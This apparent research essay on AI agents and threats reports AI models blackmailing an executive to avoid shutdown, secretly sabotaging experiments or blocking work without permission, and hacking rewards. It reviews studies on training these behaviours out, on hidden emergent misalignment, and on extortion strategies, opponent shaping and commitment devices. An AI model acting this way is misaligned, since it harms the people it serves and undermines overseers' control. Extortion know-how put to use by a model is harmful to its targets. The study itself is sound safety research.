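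The simulation is weaker evidence about whether models are disposed to coerce than about whether they know how. Payne had the models play national leaders, including one he had described as unpredictable, and in some scenarios he told them that the opportunity might not come again. A model that threatens a fictional superpower under those instructions might never threaten a customer. The Claude model he used also predates Anthropic's changes to its safety training after the blackmail results.

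### Where the blackmail came from

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's own explanation of the blackmail. The researchers considered three possible causes. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour while training Claude to behave well, or training other skills might have produced it as a side effect. The safety training might also have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

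The researchers now think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats without the tools an agent uses. A model given control of a mailbox seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests it was drawing on general expectations about AIs. The researchers also found that misbehaviour declined during later training, even in a model that had received no special help, which counts against the two other explanations.

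Press coverage emphasised the stories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. Developers might want less of this text if it is the cause, but closing the gap would require teaching models more about how to behave in the situations the text describes.

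Anthropic mostly did the latter. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios resembling the test, each offering an AI an unethical way to achieve its goal. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI didn't take that option. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on responses in which the AI also discussed its values and obligations reduced the rate to about 3%.

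In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as how to arbitrate a copyright dispute, and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself has nothing to gain from misbehaving. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of the more direct training. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

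Sample reasoning from before and after this training is relevant to whether understanding threats makes an agent coercive. Before the training, a typical model noted that using the affair might count as blackmail but went ahead because so much was at stake. Afterwards, a model listed blackmail as its first option, explained how it would work, and rejected it as manipulative and unethical. The later model evidently understood the threat as well as the earlier one did, but was less willing to make it.

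Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company's shorter public account, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never blackmailing anyone. Some of these scores are more informative than others. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than its successors. Newer models may also have read about the test, which Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers avoided that problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining had finished before the test was published.

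A model that has stopped blackmailing people may still act against them in other ways. In one of the newer simulations by Lynch and colleagues, managers overrule an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The Claude models never did so secretly, but Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team about it. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

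### Learning from descriptions of AI

If stories about AIs can shape a model's behaviour, research papers about AIs might do so too. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a model overwrites the tests that check its code so that they always pass.

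The researchers had a language model write two large collections of documents about a fictional situation. One collection says that Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other says that it never does. Both discuss reward hacking at length and use its vocabulary about equally often, but neither contains demonstrations of it. The researchers trained several models on one collection or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat.

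In the largest model, documents describing Claude as a cheat raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents describing it as honest lowered the rate to 3.5%. In a smaller Haiku model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The second-largest model in one series showed no increase, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. But both sets of documents discuss reward hacking, so the opposite effects came from what they claimed about Claude and can't be explained by exposure to the topic alone.

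Even the reassuring documents made the largest model reason more often about how to obtain reward. The share of responses containing such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after the incriminating documents. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the reassuring documents explain that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. The model reasoned about reward more often but cheated less. The analogous result for threats would be an agent that considers blackmail more often but commits it less often.

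Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the effect from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on about 550 billion tokens of text. This scale is small by current standards, but it allowed them to vary the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in difficult situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

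To test the models, the researchers used questions describing a situation in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid a shutdown, and offering one aligned action and one misaligned action. They had built the synthetic documents around some of these questions and kept other questions back. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions kept back |
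|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's results support the worry that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the model that read about AIs behaving well did much better still, even though it had also read all the ordinary writing. Many of the documents it read describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, often with its reasons. The researchers suggest that the filtered model was probably just ignorant of such dilemmas, which gave it some protection.

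The harmful documents had a surprisingly small effect. Thousands of them for each related question raised the misalignment rate by only six percentage points, and they had no effect on held-out questions. Good examples, by contrast, did carry over to new situations. This difference is tentative because the ordinary model already chose the misaligned action nearly half the time and the experiment was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points. The models also chose between only two answers, which is very different from writing a blackmail email.

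The explanation for both experiments is that a model learns what kind of character an AI assistant is from the many descriptions of AIs in its pretraining data. When it is later told that it is an AI, it predicts what such a character would do and acts accordingly. On this account, a description of AI systems that blackmail their operators could be more dangerous than a general explanation of how blackmail works. Schelling's books explain threats in great detail, but a model wouldn't learn from them that AIs make threats. It could learn that much more easily from Anthropic's report on its email test. *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites the experiment by Hu and colleagues as a reason for more caution about publishing such material.

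### What later training removes

After pretraining and before release, companies put models through post-training, in which the models learn from example conversations and feedback on their answers. If post-training removed everything harmful that a model had learned from documents, there would be little reason to worry about the documents.

Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training eliminated attempts to overwrite tests or reduced them to a rate indistinguishable from zero. It also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour in all but one case, where a slight increase in deceptive reasoning remained. Subtler changes, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they want to hear, sometimes remained in a weaker form.

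A follow-up experiment was less reassuring. The researchers took models that reasoned very little about reward after post-training and trained them further in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models began to cheat more, but those that had earlier read the incriminating documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had apparently left a tendency that the ordinary tests no longer detected but that further training could bring back.

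In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of training on examples of well-behaved AIs also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining also did somewhat better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

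The timing of the exposure seems to matter as well as its content. In another example of the effect of framing, Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to be ruthless before examples in which the AI still behaved well, and this reduced misbehaviour more than the other instructions did. The model presumably learned to behave well even under pressure to do otherwise. Text that encourages ruthlessness can therefore be useful in training if the examples that follow it teach the opposite.

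### Practising bad behaviour

Reading about misconduct is different from being rewarded for it. Anthropic's *Reward tampering*, which describes older work, examines whether a model that learns to exploit small loopholes in its training might go on to do something worse. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the experiment, models practised on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, and some then altered their own reward function, the program that scores them.

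Researchers call a broader version of this effect emergent misalignment. After training on a narrow kind of harmful example, a previously well-behaved model starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that this also happens in realistic post-training. The title gives reward hacking as the source. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever earns it reward.) Tice and colleagues hoped that reading about well-behaved AIs would protect their models against emergent misalignment, but it didn't.

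One partial defence is to tell the model during training that someone has asked for the bad behaviour it is being trained on. The behaviour is then weaker evidence to the model that acting badly is part of its character. But it may be hard to tell whether a defence has worked. According to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers". A model might pass its tests and still misbehave when some feature of its training reappears.

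Emergent misalignment is probably the best reason to be careful with training on threats, because some research on threats would require training a model to make them. A team that wants to test whether its purchasing agent resists extortion needs a model that is good at extortion, and the obvious way to train one is to reward it each time a target pays, which amounts to narrow training in harmful behaviour. The team could limit the risk by keeping this model away from customers and never using its weights or transcripts to train other models, except as examples of what to resist.

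Developers could also teach extortion by accident. Suppose a company trains two copies of an agent to bargain with each other and rewards each for the money it makes. If the copies sometimes give in to threats, reinforcement learning will favour threatening them, even if the training data includes no documents about extortion. To prevent this, the developers would have to recognise threats when they appeared and stop rewarding them, which takes some understanding of threats.

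### From reward hacking to extortion

None of these experiments trained a model to analyse threats and then measured whether it made more threats. Oesterheld and colleagues did fine-tune models on threats, but to change how the models responded to threats. Any conclusion about extortion therefore depends on how similar extortion is to the behaviour the experiments covered.

The results should carry over fairly well in one respect. If a model learns what kind of character an AI is, there is no obvious reason for this to affect only reward hacking. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. If favourable descriptions of AIs can reduce blackmail, unfavourable ones can probably increase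 it, but the bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* had a weak effect, so the increase could be much smaller.

One reason to expect a smaller effect from published research is that there is so little of it. Suppose people eventually write 1,000 papers on AI and threats, each about 15,000 tokens long. Together they would be 15 million tokens, or 0.003% of a training set of 500 billion. Tice and colleagues used more than 300 times as much text about misbehaving AIs to get their increase of six percentage points. Hu and colleagues needed less, since most of the change they observed came within the first 59 million tokens, but they trained on those documents in one concentrated stage. A company would be doing something similar if it fine-tuned an agent on the 1,000 papers, but not if it left them scattered among the rest of the internet text in its training set.

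Reward hacking and extortion also differ in how often training rewards them. Many training tasks have loopholes, so if a model picks up an inclination to cheat from documents, training can often reinforce it. Training on mathematics or programming would offer few chances to reinforce an inclination to threaten people, but training on competitive bargaining would offer many. The models trained on bargaining may also be the ones most likely to read about threats.

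A more direct experiment seems feasible. Researchers could train one copy of a model on neutral analyses of threats, a second on analyses in which an AI considers a threat and rejects it, and a third on unrelated material, using the same amount of text for each. They could then run Anthropic's email test on each copy, with and without a motive and with and without an honest way out, to see whether the training had changed its disposition to blackmail. To measure ability, they could order each copy to extort money from a simulated target and record how often the target paid. On the present evidence, the analyses that end in rejection would probably make blackmail less common, and the neutral ones might have very little effect, but this is a guess.

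### Tools that make threats credible

Learning more about threats might make a model better at making them without changing how inclined it is to do so. The models in Payne's games reasoned about commitment without lessons from him, so another general explanation of the subject probably wouldn't add much. Research could make a bigger difference by producing tools that let agents make binding commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* both warn that such tools support threats as well as promises, and a small calculation shows why the two are hard to separate.

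Suppose a buyer has to pay 40 in advance for goods that are worth 60 to him. If he thinks the seller will deliver with probability *r*, he expects to gain

60*r* − 40,

so he should pay only if *r* is above two thirds. The target in Alice's game has almost the same problem, since it should concede only if the probability that she follows through is also above two thirds. Now suppose someone invents a service that makes an agent's conditional commitments completely reliable. Both probabilities rise to 1. The buyer pays and gains 20, and the target concedes and loses 40. The service only has to enforce a rule of the form "if this happens, do that", and the rule doesn't reveal whether the other party will welcome the result.

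Designers could try to build a tool that supports only promises. In escrow, for instance, a third party holds the goods and can do nothing with them except release them to the buyer once he has paid. Alice could not use escrow to commit herself to inflicting a harm of 60. But extortion also involves a promise, because the target has to believe that the harm won't happen if it complies. In Anthropic's scenario, Kyle had reason to doubt this, because Alex would still have had the emails after he cancelled the shutdown and could have made another demand. A service that reliably destroyed the emails once he complied would have made giving in more attractive, even though it only enforced a promise.

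Alex's threat was also weak because, if Kyle ignored it and went ahead with the shutdown, Alex would no longer exist to tell anyone about the affair. To make the threat credible, Alex would have had to schedule the emails to go out unless somebody stopped them, and an ordinary delayed-send function might have been enough. Developers who worry about commitment devices therefore have to consider everyday office software as well as smart contracts.

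An agent in Alex's position would also be unusually hard to deter. It is about to be deleted, so it loses almost nothing by sending a damaging email. Its threshold in the threat game is therefore close to zero, and threatening Kyle is worthwhile even if he is very unlikely to give in. Kyle's resolve can't protect him, so his safety depends on what the agent is disposed to do and which tools it has.

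## What happens to AI agents that are left unprepared for threats?

In Anthropic's email test, an AI system threatened a person. AI agents will receive threats too, and if researchers postpone work on the subject, nobody will have taught the agents how to respond.

An unprepared agent lacks only training and testing. If it runs on a language model, it has read about ransom notes and protection rackets in many novels and news reports. Unlike Schelling's ignorant targets, such as the child who is crying too loudly to hear, it can understand Alice's message, but it may still answer badly.

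### Pointless threats

Oesterheld and colleagues found some evidence of how unprepared models respond to threats in preliminary trials for their test of surrogate goals. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat is a threat to do something the target has no reason to mind, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends its advertising campaign.

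The researchers think the training data probably explains this. People rarely make pointless threats, and when a threat in a story looks pointless, there is usually a hidden reason for it. If one character demands $100 from another and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread if refused, the reader will assume that the victim has some reason to fear the bread. A model that has learned to continue such stories will reasonably predict that the victim pays, but an agent that acts on this prediction loses $100.

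This mistake could be expensive because pointless threats cost so little to make. Suppose an agent gives in to any threat one time in ten, which is too seldom for Alice's usual threat to pay. If she threatens instead to do something harmless that costs her only 1, she expects to gain

41 × 0.1 − 1 = 3.1,

and the agent expects to lose 4. She doesn't need damaging information or any other way of hurting the agent, so anyone who can send it a message could do the same.

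Never giving in looks like a much better habit, although Oesterheld and colleagues say it is unclear whether it is a reasonable strategy. An unprepared agent also has this habit only by accident, and nobody has checked it. The researchers made the models' answers more varied by extending the prompt, so the habit apparently depends on the wording. Alice can try different wordings too. If an agent gives in to a bluff only 5% of the time, and she sends it 20 bluffs that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 64%.

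The paper reports no concession rates for these preliminary trials. It appeared in April 2026 but covers older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), and the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models may be much better at spotting a pointless threat. They may also concede less often, since the models in Payne's nuclear simulation never chose a concession. But those models were playing national leaders who could fight back, which a purchasing agent usually can't do.

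To proceed with their experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues added an instruction telling the models not to give in to pointless threats. Preparing an agent this way takes very little effort, but a developer who had never tried a pointless threat on its agent wouldn't know that the agent needed the instruction.

### Extortion without a message

An agent that learns from experience can lose to an extorter even if it doesn't understand threats. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how this happens in a simple game.

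In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, though, each can reward or punish the other for earlier choices.

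Press and Dyson showed that one player, the extorter, can secure most of the gains from cooperation while remembering only the previous round. In one of their examples, she chooses as follows:

| Previous round | Probability that she cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| She cooperated and he defected | 1/2 |
| She defected and he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these probabilities, the players' average scores in a long game satisfy

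her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1),

whatever he does. Each player would get 1 a round if both always defected, so for every point he gains above that level, she gains three. The multiplier 3 is called the extortion factor.

Suppose he always cooperates. If she cooperates in a fraction *v* of the rounds, then *v* has to satisfy

*v* = (11/13)*v* + (7/26)(1 − *v*),

which gives *v* = 7/11. He gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. She gets 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, an average of about 3.73. The same method gives the results for opponents who cooperate less often:

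| How often he cooperates | Extorter's score | His score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent who simply adapts will notice that he earns more when he cooperates more, and he will drift towards always cooperating. Each step raises his payoff, but he ends up with 1.91 a round when fair cooperation would have given him 3. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who improved their strategies in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. All of them ended up giving the extorter her maximum of 3.94 and getting 1.59 themselves, although Press and Dyson didn't prove that this must always happen. They did prove that an opponent who takes the last thousand rounds into account has no advantage over one who remembers only the last round.

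The extorter in this game never announces anything, so she isn't strictly making a threat. But her strategy has much the same effect as telling her opponent to cooperate on her terms or be left with a payoff of 1. If he learns from his rewards, she can influence him through those alone, so his ignorance doesn't protect him the way it protects Schelling's targets.

If he understands what she is doing, however, he gains the option of defecting until she offers better terms. Each round of defection lowers his score by 0.91 compared with giving in, and hers by 2.73. Suppose that 100 rounds of this persuade her to play fairly, so that both get 3 a round from then on. He has lost about 91 points, but he now gets 1.09 more a round than he would by giving in, so he recovers the loss after 84 more rounds.

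Press and Dyson describe this as an ultimatum game, in which the threatener proposes a division and her opponent can accept or reject it. He has a reason to reject her offer only if he has a theory of mind, meaning he realises that she has a strategy and might change it. Even then, refusing works only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", he only hurts himself by holding out. A policy of refusal always loses against threateners like this, who go ahead regardless.

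Later papers doubted that extortion would spread. Two extorters who both use a factor of 3 get only 1 each, because no other pair of scores satisfies both their equations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that generous strategies do better in evolving populations. These results may be encouraging about the long run, but they don't help an agent facing an extorter now.

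It is also unclear whether people adapt as the theory assumes. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), an earlier laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues appeared to refute Press and Dyson, but the 2015 paper's title states that extortion does better.

### Learning agents that exploit each other

Language models can exploit other models that learn from experience. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to play repeated games against each other. In the baseline, each copy learned from its own rewards and treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies learned to defect, and each got a reward of 1.00 per round.

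The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper, an agent that learns to influence how another agent learns. The ordinary copy updated itself after every game of 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only after a series of five games, so its training rewarded it for the way the other copy changed. (The payoffs are not the same as Press and Dyson's, so the scores aren't comparable with theirs.)

| Game | Each player without shaping | Shaper | Its opponent |
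|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have secured a payoff of at least 1 per round by defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply and held steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating. Finally, it almost stopped cooperating. In chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training, so the opponent learned to swerve. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past rounds was not enough to make it a successful shaper.

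The opponent in this experiment changed its weights after every game. An agent whose weights stay fixed after release can't be shaped in this way unless its developer later trains it on records of its dealings. But agents can also adapt within a single conversation or game by responding to what has happened so far, and this may be enough for an extorter to shape their behavior.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They first trained one agent against many opponents with randomly chosen strategies, and it learned to work out what kind of opponent it was facing and find the best response before the game ended. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt,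 so that the first cooperated on unfair terms. The second agent learned this without being given a theory of extortion, because extortion was the most rewarding way to treat an opponent that always looked for the best response.

When the researchers trained two agents that had learned to extort against each other, the agents became more cooperative. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and both adapted. Training agents against a mixture of learning agents and random strategies also led to cooperation, while agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. Extortion therefore did the most damage when only one agent had learned it. This is a reason to worry about leaving some agents unprepared while others learn to bargain hard, although the networks were small and the result concerns a single game.

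Shaping can also help both sides. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested it in a game where two hunters do best if they both go after a stag, but each can settle for a hare alone. Without shaping, the models scored 1.30 each, because they mostly settled for hares. With a shaper, both scored 3.96. The same skill produced exploitation or cooperation depending on the payoffs, so a developer who kept its agents away from the subject would give up the cooperation as well as the exploitation.

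Neither experiment used ordinary language, and neither measured what a negotiating or purchasing agent loses under pressure. A developer could measure this fairly easily by giving its agent authority to spend money in a simulated market and sending it the same demand many times, sometimes alone, sometimes with a pointless threat and sometimes with a real one. If the agent paid more often after the pointless threat than after the bare demand, threatening language alone would be influencing it. If it paid as often after a pointless threat as after a real one, it would be ignoring the harm. Without such a test, Alice may well learn how often a given agent concedes before its developer does.

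### Keeping agents ignorant

Someone who favours waiting might say that developers should go further and make their agents ignorant of threats. The obvious method is to remove the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge about biological weapons, and their results were impressive in most respects.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on one form of a test about biological threats, in which they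 couldn't compare the possible answers. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The ignorance was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of biological text, and the models still resisted learning it. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. According to the researchers, several hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo existing safeguards added after pretraining.

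But the filtered models could use the information when they were given it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models the passage that contained each answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models much worse at using the passages. No defence the researchers tried withstood the combination of the passages and further training.

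This weakness matters far more for threats than for biology. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon hopes to get knowledge they lack from the model, whereas a threatener already has the knowledge and needs the agent to have it too for her threat to work. Alice has to tell the agent what she wants, what she will do if it refuses, and why it should believe her. In effect, she writes the passage that contains the answer. She can even point out that a loss of 60 is worse than a loss of 40.

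Alice has no reason to tell the agent that carrying out the threat would leave her 10 worse off, or that she would never have approached an agent that reliably refuses. If the developer has also removed all discussion of these points from the training data, the agent has only Alice's account to go on. It can compare its losses from giving in and from refusing, but it has never read the arguments for refusing.

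Another difference is that anyone can write a threat for free. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material, by contrast, may be hard for an attacker to get, since the whole collection of datasets and tests from which they took their biological material cost more than $200,000 to make.

Threats would also be harder to filter out than text about dangerous viruses, which contains unusual words that a program can search for. A threat may contain no word more distinctive than "unless". Removing every document that contains a threat would also remove a good deal of history, law, fiction and news. Circuit breaking might come closer to producing an agent that can't process threats, but that agent would probably also struggle with a supplier's notice about an overdue invoice.

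### When exposure helps

Removing bad examples can also make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about 1 billion parameters on clean web text, with different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. A third was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity on one of their two tests, where higher scores are worse, was as follows:

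| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues think the exposure gave it a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which let them suppress the toxicity without disturbing much else. In support of this explanation, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with toxic text.

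Strong steering damaged this model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. But on this test, weak steering did very little damage and still made this model less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. On the other test, the clean model under strong steering was less toxic than this model under weak steering. Adding more than 10% toxic text reduced the benefit.

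O'Brien and colleagues suggest a speculative way to reconcile these results with their own. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can remove the knowledge. A propensity, such as a tendency to write abuse or go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model may need to understand the bad behaviour to avoid it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues complicates this explanation a little, because filtering out discussion of AI made their model choose misaligned actions less often.

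If the distinction is roughly right, giving in to threats is a propensity, since an agent doesn't need any rare fact to hand over money when someone threatens it. The toxicity findings suggest that its training data may even contain too few pointless threats, since a model that had read many of them, and seen people ignore them, might have learned to ignore them too. No one seems to have tried this in pretraining, and toxicity is very different from bargaining, so it's unclear how much exposure would help.

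Filtering training data might be more useful against the coercive agent than for protecting the exploitable one. Detailed instructions for building a device that makes threats credible are precise and probably appear in few documents, so a developer could leave those documents out while keeping ordinary material about threats and how people resist them. The benefit would be limited if the agent could search the web, because it could find the instructions and use them as easily as the filtered models used their passages about biology.

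## Can the work wait until AI systems can be trusted to do it?

Keeping agents ignorant of threats would at best postpone the problem, because somebody still has to work out how agents should respond to threats. People who favour waiting would leave this work to future AI systems that are more capable than today's researchers and that developers have good reason to trust.

### The case for leaving it to AI

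*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 essay by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, criticises some common reasons for expecting advanced AIs to avoid conflict. One commenter didn't see why most of the problems it raised couldn't "just be left to the AIs", since they were technical problems in bargaining and decision theory (the study of rational choice), which AIs should be good at. The commenter also doubted that present work would be much use to a superintelligence, which would have very strong reasons to solve the problems itself and would know what the world looked like by then.

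DiGiovanni replied that some of the work can safely wait, though less than the commenter thought. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) had already written that well-aligned AI assistants could plausibly make the research drastically faster, and had recommended giving low priority to questions that can wait for such assistants.

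The commenter expects the research to be redundant, and none of these people wants to wait because it is dangerous. Someone who does think it is dangerous has another reason to wait. Human theorists publish papers, which extortionists can read and which may end up in training data. A trusted AI could do the same work on one company's computers and hand over only a finished policy for answering threats, without the analysis of how threats succeed. If it did ten years of human work in a week, there would also be much less time for anything to leak. On this argument, waiting avoids most of the hazard, and the only downside is whatever goes wrong in the meantime.

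An AI that studies threats has to understand them, so its developers should want to know that it is robust before it starts. The obvious way to find out is to test it against threats, but that requires some of the research they meant to postpone. Isolation would help. If the company kept the AI where no threatener could reach it and read everything it wrote, the AI would have less need to resist extortion. The company would still have to recognise a bad policy if the AI produced one.

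It is also unclear what a better solution would be. DiGiovanni doubts that decision theory has a single right answer that all AIs will find, so even an AI that is trying to help might decide to take risks that people would reject. For example, it could disagree with people about how much danger to accept in order to deter threats. A policy of refusing to give in becomes a bigger gamble as the threatened harm grows. Although an AI can do the calculations, the people who would suffer the harm may want to decide for themselves whether to take that gamble.

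### When work on conflict still matters

Clifton and colleagues asked when it would make any difference to do technical work on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. They concluded that two things have to be true.

The AGIs must sometimes fail to avoid conflict by themselves. This could happen because conflict isn't costly by their own standards, meaning there is no outcome they would all prefer to it, or because they aren't capable enough to avoid conflicts that are costly.

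This research is also worth doing only if it adds something to ordinary alignment work. Here, alignment means intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its overseers want. The research could add something if intent alignment isn't enough to prevent conflicts that the overseers would reject on reflection. It could also help if alignment fails, since developers might be able to make even a misaligned AI less prone to conflict.

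Clifton and colleagues were mainly thinking of catastrophic wars between AGIs. For threats, some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others.

The condition that conflict doesn't leave both sides worse off can't hold for ordinary threats, because when Alice carries one out, both she and the target would rather she had never made it. It could hold if Alice were spiteful enough. If she gained 0.2 for every unit the target lost, inflicting a harm of 60 would bring her 12, more than the 10 she would lose by doing it. She would want to do it whatever the target answered, so her announcement would no longer be a threat.

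In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely but points out that milder ones also increase the risk of conflict. Suppose Alice gains only 0.1 for every unit the target loses. If she carries out her threat, she now loses 4 on balance instead of 10, and a concession is worth 44 to her instead of 40. Her threshold falls from 0.2 to 4/48, or about 0.08, so she has reason to threaten a target that gives in only one time in ten.

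An AI might become spiteful in training if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then benefit from hurting an opponent even when doing so lowers its own payoff. Developers have to choose their training methods before any trusted AI exists to advise them. Avoiding this kind of selection doesn't require teaching an agent anything about threats, so working on it early poses little hazard.

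**Insufficient capabilities.** Clifton gives several reasons AGIs might fail to avoid a destructive conflict. They may not know how willing the other side is to fight, be unable to make a peace agreement binding, or make commitments that turn out to be incompatible. Very capable AIs might deal with the first two problems by inspecting copies of each other, or by jointly building a successor to carry out their agreement. But early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can do either. Making themselves more transparent might also take so long that they would fall behind a rival.

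With ordinary threats, the dangerous abilities come especially early. Anyone can threaten an agent that reads email, and the agent can give in as soon as it has authority to spend money. It is much harder to work out a good policy of refusal and convince outsiders that the agent will keep to it. Some purchasing agents are probably already able to give in to threats but not yet able to refuse them credibly.

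Greater capability wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, either. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. One argument is that conflict leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Although that may be clear afterwards, an agent that is uncertain about the other side can still find the risk worth taking beforehand. If Alice thinks a target will concede with a probability of 0.9, she expects to gain 35 by threatening it, even after accounting for the one time in ten she will have to carry out the threat. Greater intelligence would change her decision only if it helped her discover which targets would refuse.

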